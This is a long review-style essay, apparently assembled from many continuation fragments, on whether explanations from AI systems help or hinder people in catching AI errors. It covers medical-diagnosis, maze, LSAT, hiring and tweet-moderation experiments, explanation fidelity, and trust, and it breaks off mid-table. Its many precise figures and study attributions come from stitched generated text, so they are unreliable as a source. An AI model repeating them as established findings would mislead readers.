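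The draft also includes a table of group averages that shows a gain of 6.3 points and a loss of 4.9, which puts the break-even accuracy at 44%. A regression estimates them at 6.0 and 4.4, which puts it at 42%. The draft reports an overall gain of 3.2 points, which matches the regression but not the abstract, whose figures would give 1.9. The regression's 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.3 to 8.6 points, and a loss of 8.6 would raise the break-even to 59%. All these break-even estimates are below the AI's actual accuracy, so explanations helped on balance in this experiment.

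The effects were largest when the student and the AI disagreed. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis, grouped by whether their first diagnosis was right.

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's advice | Before advice | After advice alone | After explained advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
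| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The explanation added 13.8 points when the AI was right and the student was wrong, and took away 14.4 when the student was right and the AI was wrong. Explanations thus led students to abandon correct diagnoses about as often as mistaken ones, as we would expect if explanations made all advice more persuasive.

Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate each student seemed to think the AI was. Let b be the probability that a student gave to a diagnosis before the AI recommended it, and m the AI's accuracy. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability the student should end up with:

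b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)·(1 − m)/4)

Dividing the AI's error rate by 4 spreads its errors evenly over the other four diagnoses. If a student is 40% confident in a diagnosis and an AI that is 73% accurate suggests it, the student's confidence should rise to about 88%. A student whose confidence rises to 95% is treating the AI as if it were right 88% of the time, rather than 73%.

By this measure, explanations raised the accuracy that students attributed to the AI from 83.9% to 88.2% when its advice was right, and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. The students had been told only that the AI was more than 70% accurate, so they could reasonably have assumed more than 73%. But the explanations raised the figure by similar amounts for right and wrong advice, and the students became hardly any better at telling the two apart.

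### What a wrong answer does without an explanation

Most of the harm in the table came from the wrong advice itself. Students whose first diagnosis was correct gave it a probability of 79.9%. Wrong advice alone lowered this by 44 points, to 35.7%, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 14. Without a group that saw only the prediction, researchers would have attributed the whole drop of about 58 points to the explanation.

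*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured the effect of wrong AI answers in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the animal on the bow of a pirate ship. They chose the questions and the language model so that the model's answers would nearly always be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

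Without payment for accuracy, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. Because they answered more questions with AI but got fewer right, they must have accepted the AI's wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Their confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

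The advice misled people even when they had not asked for it. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, accuracy fell from 27.1% to 7.2%. With automatic advice, accuracy rose to 14.3% when people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, but this was still only about half the accuracy of people without AI.

None of these experiments compared explained with unexplained answers. Each answer was one to three fluent sentences long rather than a bare reply, and some included invented supporting details, such as the claim that the boar's head on the ship was a recurring feature of the series. Even so, Marcoccia and colleagues show that a wrong answer can mislead people badly when it includes little or no reasoning.

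### Why reasons persuade

One possible cause is that people respond to being given a reason, regardless of its content. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz asked people at a photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. An empty reason ("because I have to make copies") worked about as well as a real one when the request was small, but no better than giving no reason when the request was larger.

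Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A placebic explanation looks like a reason but contains no information. Thirty people used a food recommendation system that gave no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Placebic explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. But with roughly ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured trust rather than whether people followed bad advice.

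The medical students' expectations give some further support. Before each recommendation, they predicted how much more certain it would make them. Students who were about to see an explanation predicted a slightly larger increase, although they had not yet read the reasons for that case. However, the difference was significant only for cases where the AI turned out to be right, and the students may have been responding to explanations they had read for earlier cases.

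The content of an explanation also matters. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which tested explanations of chest X-rays, people did worse when the AI's answer was right but its explanation contained many errors, so they evidently took in what the explanation said. But when the answer was wrong, a correct explanation misled them into accepting the answer. A reader may confirm that the features described are in the image and then accept a conclusion that does not follow from them.

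Khanna and colleagues suggest another reason why the content of explanations does so little to protect people from wrong answers. They cite an experiment in which people explained financial advice to each other. Explanations helped correct answers spread, mainly because people gave richer explanations when they were right. An AI's explanations of right and wrong diagnoses are about equally rich, so readers lose a clue that they can often use with other people. Khanna and colleagues did not test this interpretation in their own experiment. If it is correct, fluent prose from a language model would be especially hard to judge, and someone who wanted to mislead readers could exploit that.

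### The illusion of understanding

People may also accept an explained answer because they believe they understand how the AI reached it. The "illusion of explanatory depth" is people's tendency to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, with 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants without technical training studied feature attributions for individual predictions and formed an idea of how the model worked as a whole. They lowered their ratings of their own understanding after the researchers tested them on it.

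The study shows that feature attributions can leave people overconfident about how a model works, but not that this overconfidence makes them accept wrong advice. The results for the medical students provide partial evidence for that link, because explanations made the students more certain even when the AI was wrong. They averaged 0.886 with explanations and 0.840 without, on an index that runs from 0.2 for an even spread over the five diagnoses to 1 for complete certainty. However, the students could also have become more certain because they trusted the AI, without feeling that they understood it.

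### Shifting responsibility to the AI

Someone who feels that the AI is partly responsible for a decision may check its advice less carefully. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk et al., 2026) tested this idea with 200 people, who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data so that it was right about only half of the cars. About half of the participants also saw feature attributions. The researchers counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to right advice, and from a right answer to wrong advice. Afterwards, participants rated how well they understood the AI, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

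People who felt they understood the AI better switched more often to both right and wrong advice, and the two associations were almost equal (0.174 and 0.173). In the statistical model, responsibility and trust accounted for about equal parts of the link with wrong advice. After adjusting for both, people who felt they understood the AI better switched to wrong advice less often. Understanding may therefore help people resist errors, while the trust and the shift of responsibility that come with it make them more likely to accept errors.

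This is weak evidence that explanations cause the shift. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations, which made people feel that they understood the AI somewhat better. But with 200 people, seeing an explanation had no statistically significant correlation with holding the AI responsible (0.10), trusting its competence (0.10) or switching to wrong advice (0.11). The researchers asked about responsibility after the task, so people may have held the AI more responsible because they had often followed it, rather than the other way round.

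These causes can operate together, and people may also skip checking for the simpler reason that they think it isn't worth the effort. No experiment described here varied these causes separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Do long experiments make people complacent?

People in these experiments often make dozens of similar decisions in one sitting, for little money. They may get tired and start to agree with the AI, in which case the experiments would exaggerate how often people accept wrong advice elsewhere. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each subject's profession from five options. Some did all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. In each group, some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw highlighted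 words.

Every block of five biographies contained exactly one wrong answer from the AI, so the researchers could track over-reliance over time. It rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or roughly 13 points from the first block to the last, while people spent less and less time on each biography. Both trends would be expected if people became complacent. But short sessions did not clearly reduce over-reliance, and in one analysis people in short sessions were significantly more over-reliant than the others. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have been more annoying than restful. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it, however the work is divided. Zhang and colleagues consider the cause of the rise an open question.

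In the short sessions, over-reliance rose over time among people who saw explanations and fell slightly among those who did not. Explanations might make people complacent sooner, but each group had about a dozen people, so the difference could easily be noise.

Long runs of trials cannot be the whole cause, because the medical students judged only 15 cases and the film experiments had only six questions. Tiredness would also affect people whether or not they saw explanations, so it does not by itself account for the difference. A long series of similar decisions is also a realistic test for jobs in which people check an AI's advice all day, as a loan officer or a content moderator might.

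## When does an explanation help people catch an AI's mistake?

People may skip checking an AI's answer because checking isn't worth the effort. If so, an explanation should help them catch mistakes when it makes checking easy and they care about being right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and found that some explanations reduced over-reliance. Later experiments show that the benefit depends heavily on whether people can check the answer at all.

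### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat over-reliance as a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. They borrow an idea from behavioural economics, that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, how much effort each approach takes against how much they value a right answer. Someone who sees an AI's answer can accept it with no effort, ignore it and solve the task alone, or check it first and solve the task only if it turns out to be wrong.

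They state the account in words, but a simple calculation shows how it works. Let p be the AI's accuracy, s the time a person needs to solve the task alone, and v the time they need to check the AI's answer. If the check always reveals a mistake, checking first takes on average:

v + (1 − p)·s

Checking the AI's explanation first, and solving the task only if the AI is wrong, is quicker than solving the task alone only if the time to check (v) is less than the probability that the AI is right (p) times the time to solve the task (s). Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a large maze takes 60 seconds to solve. If the explanation takes 10 seconds to check, checking first takes 22 seconds on average. If it takes 50 seconds to check, checking first takes 62 seconds on average, so the person may as well ignore it. In a small maze that takes 5 seconds to solve and 4 to check, both methods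 average 5 seconds, so the explanation saves no time.

Accepting the AI's answer is still quicker than checking it, so people also need a reason to check. If a right answer earns 50 cents, a reliable check of an AI that is right 80% of the time is worth 10 cents on average. If a right answer earns 1 cent, the check is worth 0.2 cents. The check is also worth less as the AI improves: at 99% accuracy, it is worth 0.5 cents even with the 50-cent reward.

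Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier explanations didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. People can judge whether a review is positive about as fast as they can study the highlighted words, and an argument for an answer to an LSAT question may be as hard to follow as the question itself.

### Five studies with mazes

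In the maze studies, people recruited online had to find which of four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in pilot tests (83.5%). Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

The five studies had 731 participants in total. Two of the studies reused data from earlier groups, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 731.

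| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw the highlighted route | Highlights clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Highlighted route or written directions | Less over-reliance with highlights, in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 (31 new) | How obvious the explanation made a mistake | Least over-reliance with the most obvious version |
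| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze, and whether people saw highlights | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus, and with highlights |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size or type of explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations that saved more effort |

The first study's results follow the predicted order. On the statistical model's scale, where zero means no effect, highlights reduced over-reliance by 0.16 in small mazes (95% interval −1.68 to 2.17), 0.92 in medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08) and 1.74 in large ones (0.89 to 2.76). But these intervals overlap a lot, and the researchers report no direct test of whether the effect grew with maze size. Also, all six people in a trial run had solved the small mazes, so there was probably little over-reliance for the highlights to reduce.

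Written directions ("left, up, right, up") describe the same route as the highlights, but people have to trace it themselves. Compared with the AI's answer alone, the directions made no difference to over-reliance in mazes of any size, which suggests that adding an explanation does not always make wrong advice more persuasive.

In the third study, one version of the explanation stopped the line where the AI crossed a wall, and another coloured the line blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue line accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong answers each. To colour the line, a system must also detect that the AI has crossed a wall, and a system that can do this could simply withhold the answer. The result therefore shows that people reject answers they know to be wrong, but not that a practical explanation could achieve the same.

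In the fifth study, people repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer for one that also had an explanation. They would give up about 17 more credits for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. These sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents. People evidently value explanations that save them work, but this doesn't show that they weigh the effort against the benefits each time they decide whether to check the AI's answer.

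### Do higher stakes make people check?

The larger bonus reduced over-reliance in the mazes, as the account predicts. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying people for accuracy also helped, though they still did much worse than they would have without AI. But in Johnson's experiment on an invented bone disease, people with more at stake followed wrong advice more often.

One possible reason is that a person who wants the maze bonus can always check the AI's answer by tracing the route. Someone who is unsure of a diagnosis and can't check it may see the AI's answer as the safer choice, especially when a mistake would be serious. Neither experiment tested this, but if it is right, higher stakes reduce over-reliance only when people have a good way to check.

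The account is also hard to test. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried a similar one with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which highlights marked the AI's answer in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They suspect that even the harder version, with five paragraphs, was too easy to skim, and many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. This is reasonable, but without a separate measure of effort, researchers can attribute any failure to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard. The maze experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but a bank or hospital can't use them to predict whether its own explanations will.

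Most explanations in use today are probably harder to check than a line drawn through a maze. Vasconcelos says developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task by hand (*AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, a 2023 news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI).

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

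Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that an explanation can help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, but only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They compare the maze to a well-known class of computer science problems that are slow to solve but quick to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match.

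The same form of explanation can let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that supports this, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can confirm very little, because the review may go on to call the film terrible.

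The loan officer can confirm that the applicant missed two payments, but no explanation can prove that he will default, because that depends on future events. An explanation might still expose an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to be rare, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the explanation may lead people to reject a correct answer.

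After spotting an AI's mistake, people still have to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 categories with help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the AI is right, and they solve the problem themselves when it is wrong. The person who is 80% accurate alone reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% with the AI's help, while the person who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

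To support their claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 did not show it. The remaining three did, but they also showed it when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

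This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and some of those decisions could have gone either way. For example, they classified two studies of multiple-choice questions about long texts differently, apparently because only one had interactive explanations. The five successes also cover a narrow range of tasks, with four on answering questions and one on mazes. Some of the 21 failures may have had another cause, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people rarely improve on an AI that is better than they are. The Wikipedia experiment doesn't fit the pattern well either, because its highlights should have made the answers easy to verify but had no large effect. However, the researchers stopped too early for this to be strong evidence.

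### Visual puzzles and logic questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports three experiments with university students. Explanations from language models worked for one kind of reasoning but not for another. The students earned 10 Israeli shekels for each right answer, so they had some reason to check the AI's answers.

In one experiment, the AI's answer made people more accurate, while the explanation only made them more confident. The 27 students solved visual puzzles by picking the missing panel in a grid of shapes, and were right 37.0% of the time before they saw the AI's answer. The explanation, either written or a heatmap, raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

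The explanations did not help people catch mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 did similar puzzles. Four groups had help from an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Their accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences between them, compared with 24.6% for the group without AI. Error recovery was 16.2% with written explanations from a language model and 37.5% when people saw the AI's probability for each option, but the differences across the four AI groups were not quite significant (p = .055). The groups also saw answers from different AI models, so the gap might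 not be due to the explanations.

The third experiment used ten LSAT questions, of which the AI again got six right. Each group had 20 students.

| What students saw | Correct advice followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
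| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Explanations from the language model raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with showing only the AI's answer, a far larger gain than the average in Haag's meta-analysis. People followed correct advice 26.7 points more often, which added 16 points to overall accuracy because the AI was right on 60% of the questions (0.6 × 26.7). They also corrected wrong advice 20 points more often, which added the other 8 (0.4 × 20). If the explanations had only made the AI more persuasive, people should have corrected fewer of its mistakes.

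Both accounts plausibly explain the contrast. A student can check an argument about an LSAT question directly against the question's text, but to check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the student has to translate the words back into shapes. The researchers suggest something similar, but their experiments can't confirm it because the AI model and the quality of the explanations changed along with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the puzzle explanations, and the newer ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT explanations.

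The LSAT result also comes from few people. Each group made only 80 decisions on wrong answers from the AI, so the rise in error recovery amounts to 38 corrected mistakes instead of 22. The researchers report exactly the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy. One of the two is probably a copying error, so the evidence on error recovery is less certain than the evidence on accuracy. The students' 72.5% accuracy was better than the AI's 60%, but no group worked without AI, so we don't know whether this was complementary performance or whether the students might have done as well alone.

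Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

### Knowing the answer already

In the mazes, highlights seemed to help most with hard tasks. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each subject's profession from five options. About half saw only the AI's answer, while the others also saw the words that counted most for and against it.

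The two studies define difficulty differently. A hard maze takes a long time, but it has one clear solution. Zhang and colleagues called a biography hard if people without AI disagreed about it. Their score was:

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people split evenly across the five professions. If 84% agree, it is 0.2.

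On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones people accepted slightly more wrong answers with highlights than without. The effect of highlights varied significantly with difficulty for agreement with the AI (p = .039) but not for accuracy (p = .118), and this finding is based on only 14 biographies. Highlights did not eliminate over-reliance, even on easy biographies. At every level of difficulty, people chose the AI's wrong answer more often when they saw it than when they worked alone.

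Zhang and colleagues suspect that people need an answer of their own to compare with the AI's, and that on hard biographies they don't have one. More effort may not help them if several professions fit the text. If so, explanations of this kind would help people catch mistakes only in decisions they could easily make themselves. The explanations could still be useful for supervising an AI that makes many easy decisions, such as clear cases in content moderation.

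In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to judge incomes or professions. Participants judged 16 cases alone, then the same cases with an AI's help while thinking aloud. The AI was wrong on six of them. Half of the AI's answers came with feature attributions, and the other half came with two similar past cases that showed both the AI's prediction and the correct answer.

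Participants overrode the AI for three main reasons. Some had a strong view of the answer before they considered the AI's reasons. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and decided to "ignore the AI prediction". Others disagreed with how much weight the AI gave to a factor such as a person's age. Still others saw a sign that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case.

Feature attributions did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes when they did not already know the answer. Across both tasks, when the AI was wrong, people who had also been wrong on their own reached the right answer in only 3 of 47 cases. People who had been right on their own kept the right answer in 13 of 31 cases, so even they gave it up more often than not. Some participants deferred to the AI because they felt unsure, and one complained that the highlighted words made them "think less".

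The similar cases sometimes gave people the evidence they lacked. When the AI had been wrong about both past cases, people corrected its mistake on the new case 20 out of 23 times. When it had been right about at least one of them, people corrected its mistake only 14 out of 55 times. With similar cases, people and the AI together were about 71% accurate on both tasks, compared with 62.5% for the AI alone and about 60% for people alone.

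This is a partial exception to Fok and Weld's claim. The incomes of two similar people can't prove what a third earns, but they are useful evidence, and Fok and Weld allow for degrees of verification. The numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. Their study also had no prediction-only condition, so they can't separate the harm done by the attributions from the harm done by the wrong answers.

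### When people could check but still followed the AI

An explanation that people can check may still mislead them. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate, from 0% to 100%, how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Everyone saw each applicant's CV and a score from an AI. Three of the scores were accurate, and the other three were 40% too low.

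Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as work experience, final grade and English skills, had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For example, one chart showed an applicant's English and final grade as weaknesses, although the CV described a fluent speaker with above-average grades. The researchers designed these charts to help people notice the mistake.

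The charts had the opposite effect. They made little difference when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were too low, people who saw the charts gave ratings closer to those scores than people who didn't. Without the charts, the CV helped people avoid some of the error.

The effort of checking can partly explain this. Comparing five bars with a CV takes about as much work as judging the CV directly, and participants spent only about 13 minutes on the whole study, including the questionnaires. But in the mazes, directions that were too hard to follow left over-reliance unchanged, whereas these charts increased reliance on the wrong scores. People who saw the charts also felt that they understood the AI better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). They may have treated the bars' agreement with the score as evidence that it was right, even though the bars contained the same error.

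## Does it matter whether the explanation is true to the model?

A bar chart explaining an AI's score can be consistent with the score and still misrepresent how the AI reached it. Even someone who studies the chart carefully will be misled about how the AI decided, so fidelity should matter to anyone who uses an explanation to decide whether to trust an answer. But readers can't see what the model computed. In experiments, they have reacted mainly to whether an explanation makes sense and fits the answer, which can also be true of an unfaithful explanation.

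### How researchers measure fidelity

Some explanations come from a stand-in, a simple model that imitates the complicated one being explained. The stand-in's fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer.

Suppose the bank's model rejects 40 of 100 applications and approves 60. The bank explains these decisions with a simple rule: reject anyone who has missed two or more payments. The rule rejects 36 of the 40 applicants the model rejects and approves 54 of the 60 it approves, so its fidelity is (36 + 54) / 100 = 90%. For comparison, a rule that approved everyone would score 60%. The bank would also be giving four rejected applicants a rule under which they should have got the loan. Fidelity doesn't measure accuracy, since a perfectly faithful rule would copy the model's mistakes too.

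The rule can give the same answers as the model for different reasons. If the model penalises certain postcodes, and people who live there also tend to miss payments, the rule can match 90% of the model's answers without mentioning postcodes. A bank could even choose the rule to hide its use of postcodes.

A heatmap makes no predictions to compare with the model's, so researchers use other tests. One is to delete the parts of the input that the heatmap marks as important. If the model's answer hardly changes, the heatmap probably marked the wrong parts. Another is to build artificial data in which they know which part determines the answer, and measure how much of that part the heatmap covers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews both tests and finds problems with each. The results of deletion tests depend on how researchers remove the input, and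 a model trained on artificial data may not rely on the part they intended. The two tests can also give conflicting results for the same heatmap.

Another test changes the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a model's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and then produced the heatmaps again. A map that reflects the model's computation should look very different afterwards. Maps from some popular methods changed little even after the researchers randomised much of the model. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects, so a map of a bird photograph could look sensible just because the bird has an outline. The test can expose a bad method, but a method that passes may still produce misleading maps.

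Researchers test written rationales by changing an input that should matter and looking at both the answer and the text. If a new postcode turns an approval into a rejection but the rationale mentions only missed payments, the rationale has left out something that affected the answer. This method finds only the omissions researchers think to look for, and it can't establish that the rest of the rationale is true.

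### Four cases for the reader

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful to the model, and the model's answer can be right or wrong. The table shows the sensible response in each case, assuming the reader knows whether the explanation is faithful.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | Accept the answer if the model's grounds are sound | Reject the answer if the flaw in the model's grounds is visible |
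| **Unfaithful explanation** | Ignore the explanation, even if it looks bad | Ignore the explanation, even if it looks good |

If a model rejects a loan applicant because of their postcode, a faithful explanation would let the loan officer overrule the decision, whereas a rationale about missed payments would hide the real reason. An unfaithful explanation can also lead the officer to overrule a correct decision. For example, the model may correctly reject an applicant who can't afford the loan, but a faulty heatmap may highlight the page number on the form, making it look as if the model relied on that.

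A faithful explanation may still lead the officer to reject a correct answer because the model reached it for a bad reason. She then gets that decision wrong but learns something true about the model, which could help her with later applications.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that unfaithful explanations can make people distrust outputs that would have helped them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) considers it "perhaps even worse" when a persuasive explanation convinces people that wrong advice is right. If the AI is usually right, the formula for team accuracy shows that a rise in misplaced distrust lowers accuracy more than an equal rise in misplaced acceptance. Accepting wrong answers may still do more harm if they are dangerous.

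In practice the officer doesn't know which row of the table describes her case. She can only see whether the explanation looks reasonable, so low fidelity doesn't protect her unless she can see some sign of it.

### Random highlights and trust

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied fidelity and accuracy in the same experiment. They recruited 327 people online and had usable answers from 286, about 32 in each of nine groups. Participants, acting as a company's social media administrator, judged whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, then judged the same tweets again with a classifier's answers on the screen.

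The classifier labelled 97%, 76% or 3% of tweets correctly. The researchers trained the worst version on reversed labels. Some groups saw no explanation, and the others saw four highlighted words in each tweet. High-fidelity highlights marked the words that most influenced the classifier, while low-fidelity highlights marked random words.

To check the difference, Papenmeier and her co-authors deleted everything except the highlighted words and ran the classifiers again. The classifiers repeated their original answers 97% to 100% of the time with high-fidelity highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with random ones. Since half of the tweets were offensive, guessing would have matched about 50% of the time, so even the random highlights contained some information about the classifiers' answers.

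The table shows average trust, from a questionnaire with 19 items.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | High-fidelity highlights | Low-fidelity highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. When the classifier was 76% accurate, random highlights lowered trust but faithful highlights didn't. At 97% accuracy, both kinds lowered trust by the same amount. At 3%, highlights made almost no difference, so they didn't lead people to trust a classifier that was almost always wrong.

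Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as they do. The words that statistically influence a classifier may not be the ones a person finds offensive, so even faithful highlights can disappoint people, especially when the classifier had seemed nearly perfect. When the classifier makes visible mistakes, faithful highlights give people some idea of the cause, which might make up for the disappointment. The experiment tested neither idea, but it found that explanations did not raise average trust at any level of classifier accuracy. In the studies that Atf and Lewis pooled, however, trust and explainability had a weak positive correlation.

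People's behaviour did not match the trust they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people gave up a correct judgement to follow the classifier's mistake. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 36% of possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. The group without highlights had reported the most trust but was the hardest to mislead, while faithful highlights seem to have misled people the most. But each person had only about one chance to make this error, so the gap between 36% and 6% amounts to roughly ten people. With the 76% classifier, the three figures were almost the same, between 11% and 13%. The researchers describe this measure as ambiguous and highly variable.

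Random highlights did make people more willing to disagree with the 76% classifier, whether or not it was right. When their own first judgement was wrong and the classifier was right, they switched to its answer 19% of the time, compared with 33% without highlights. When they and the classifier were both wrong, they changed to the right answer 19% of the time, compared with 5% without highlights. This is the reverse of the persuasive effect found in many other experiments.

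Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues followed this up with 959 people in *It's Complicated* (2022), again using three levels of classifier accuracy and three types of explanation. As before, the effect of explanations on trust depended on the classifier's accuracy, and people's reported trust differed from their behaviour.

Neither the drop in trust nor the scepticism proves that people can recognise an unfaithful explanation. Four random words from a tweet will often include words such as "the" and "on", so people could have noticed that the highlights made no sense without knowing anything about the classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept highlights that looked meaningful but were unfaithful.

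### Explanations that do not fit the answer

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested subtler faults in explanations. They asked 136 people, many of them birdwatchers, to identify the species in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. The AI was right about six of the birds, and its explanations were correct for half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones.

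About half of the participants saw a sentence describing features of the bird, such as the colours of its belly, breast and head. The sentence counted as incorrect if it contained a factual error about the species the AI had named. The other participants saw the three most similar pictures from the AI's training data, which counted as incorrect if at least two showed a different species from the AI's answer. The researchers sorted people into 83 experts and 53 non-experts by their scores on a short identification test.

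People found the AI's advice more convincing when the three similar pictures fitted its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When the AI was right, non-experts who had been wrong switched to its answer more often if the pictures fitted it, by 26 percentage points (p = .01). The difference for experts was 16 points but less certain (p = .10). When the AI was wrong, experts who had been right kept their answer 57% of the time if the pictures didn't fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did.

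Errors in the sentences had less effect. When the AI was right, non-experts switched to its answer only 3 points more often with a correct sentence than with an incorrect one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a regression, correct sentences appeared to help non-experts more than experts, but the result was right at the threshold of significance (p = .05). Perhaps non-experts didn't know enough about the species to notice that a head was the wrong colour, but could easily see that three pictures showed three different birds. Morrison and colleagues also varied how assertive the wording was, but this had no significant effect.

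The faults in the explanations also lowered non-experts' overall accuracy. With pictures, accuracy was 49.3% when the explanations were correct and 36.7% when they were not. With sentences, the figures were 48.8% and 42.9%. Even the lower figures were far above the less than 10% that non-experts achieved alone, because the AI was right half of the time.

Morrison and colleagues measured whether an explanation fitted the AI's answer, which is not the same as fidelity. The pictures came from comparing image features that the AI system had extracted, so pictures that didn't fit the answer could still have been fairly faithful to what the system treated as similar. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three similar pictures showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers counted this explanation as incorrect, even though it pointed to the right answer.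 In another, the AI correctly named a Nashville warbler but showed pictures of three unrelated species, which gave people a reason to doubt its answer.

*Fool Me Once?*, the study of chest X-rays, has useful names for cases like these. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, and the researchers combined the ratings with whether the AI's answer was right:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
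|---|---|---|
| **Highly rated explanation** | Convincing | Misleading |
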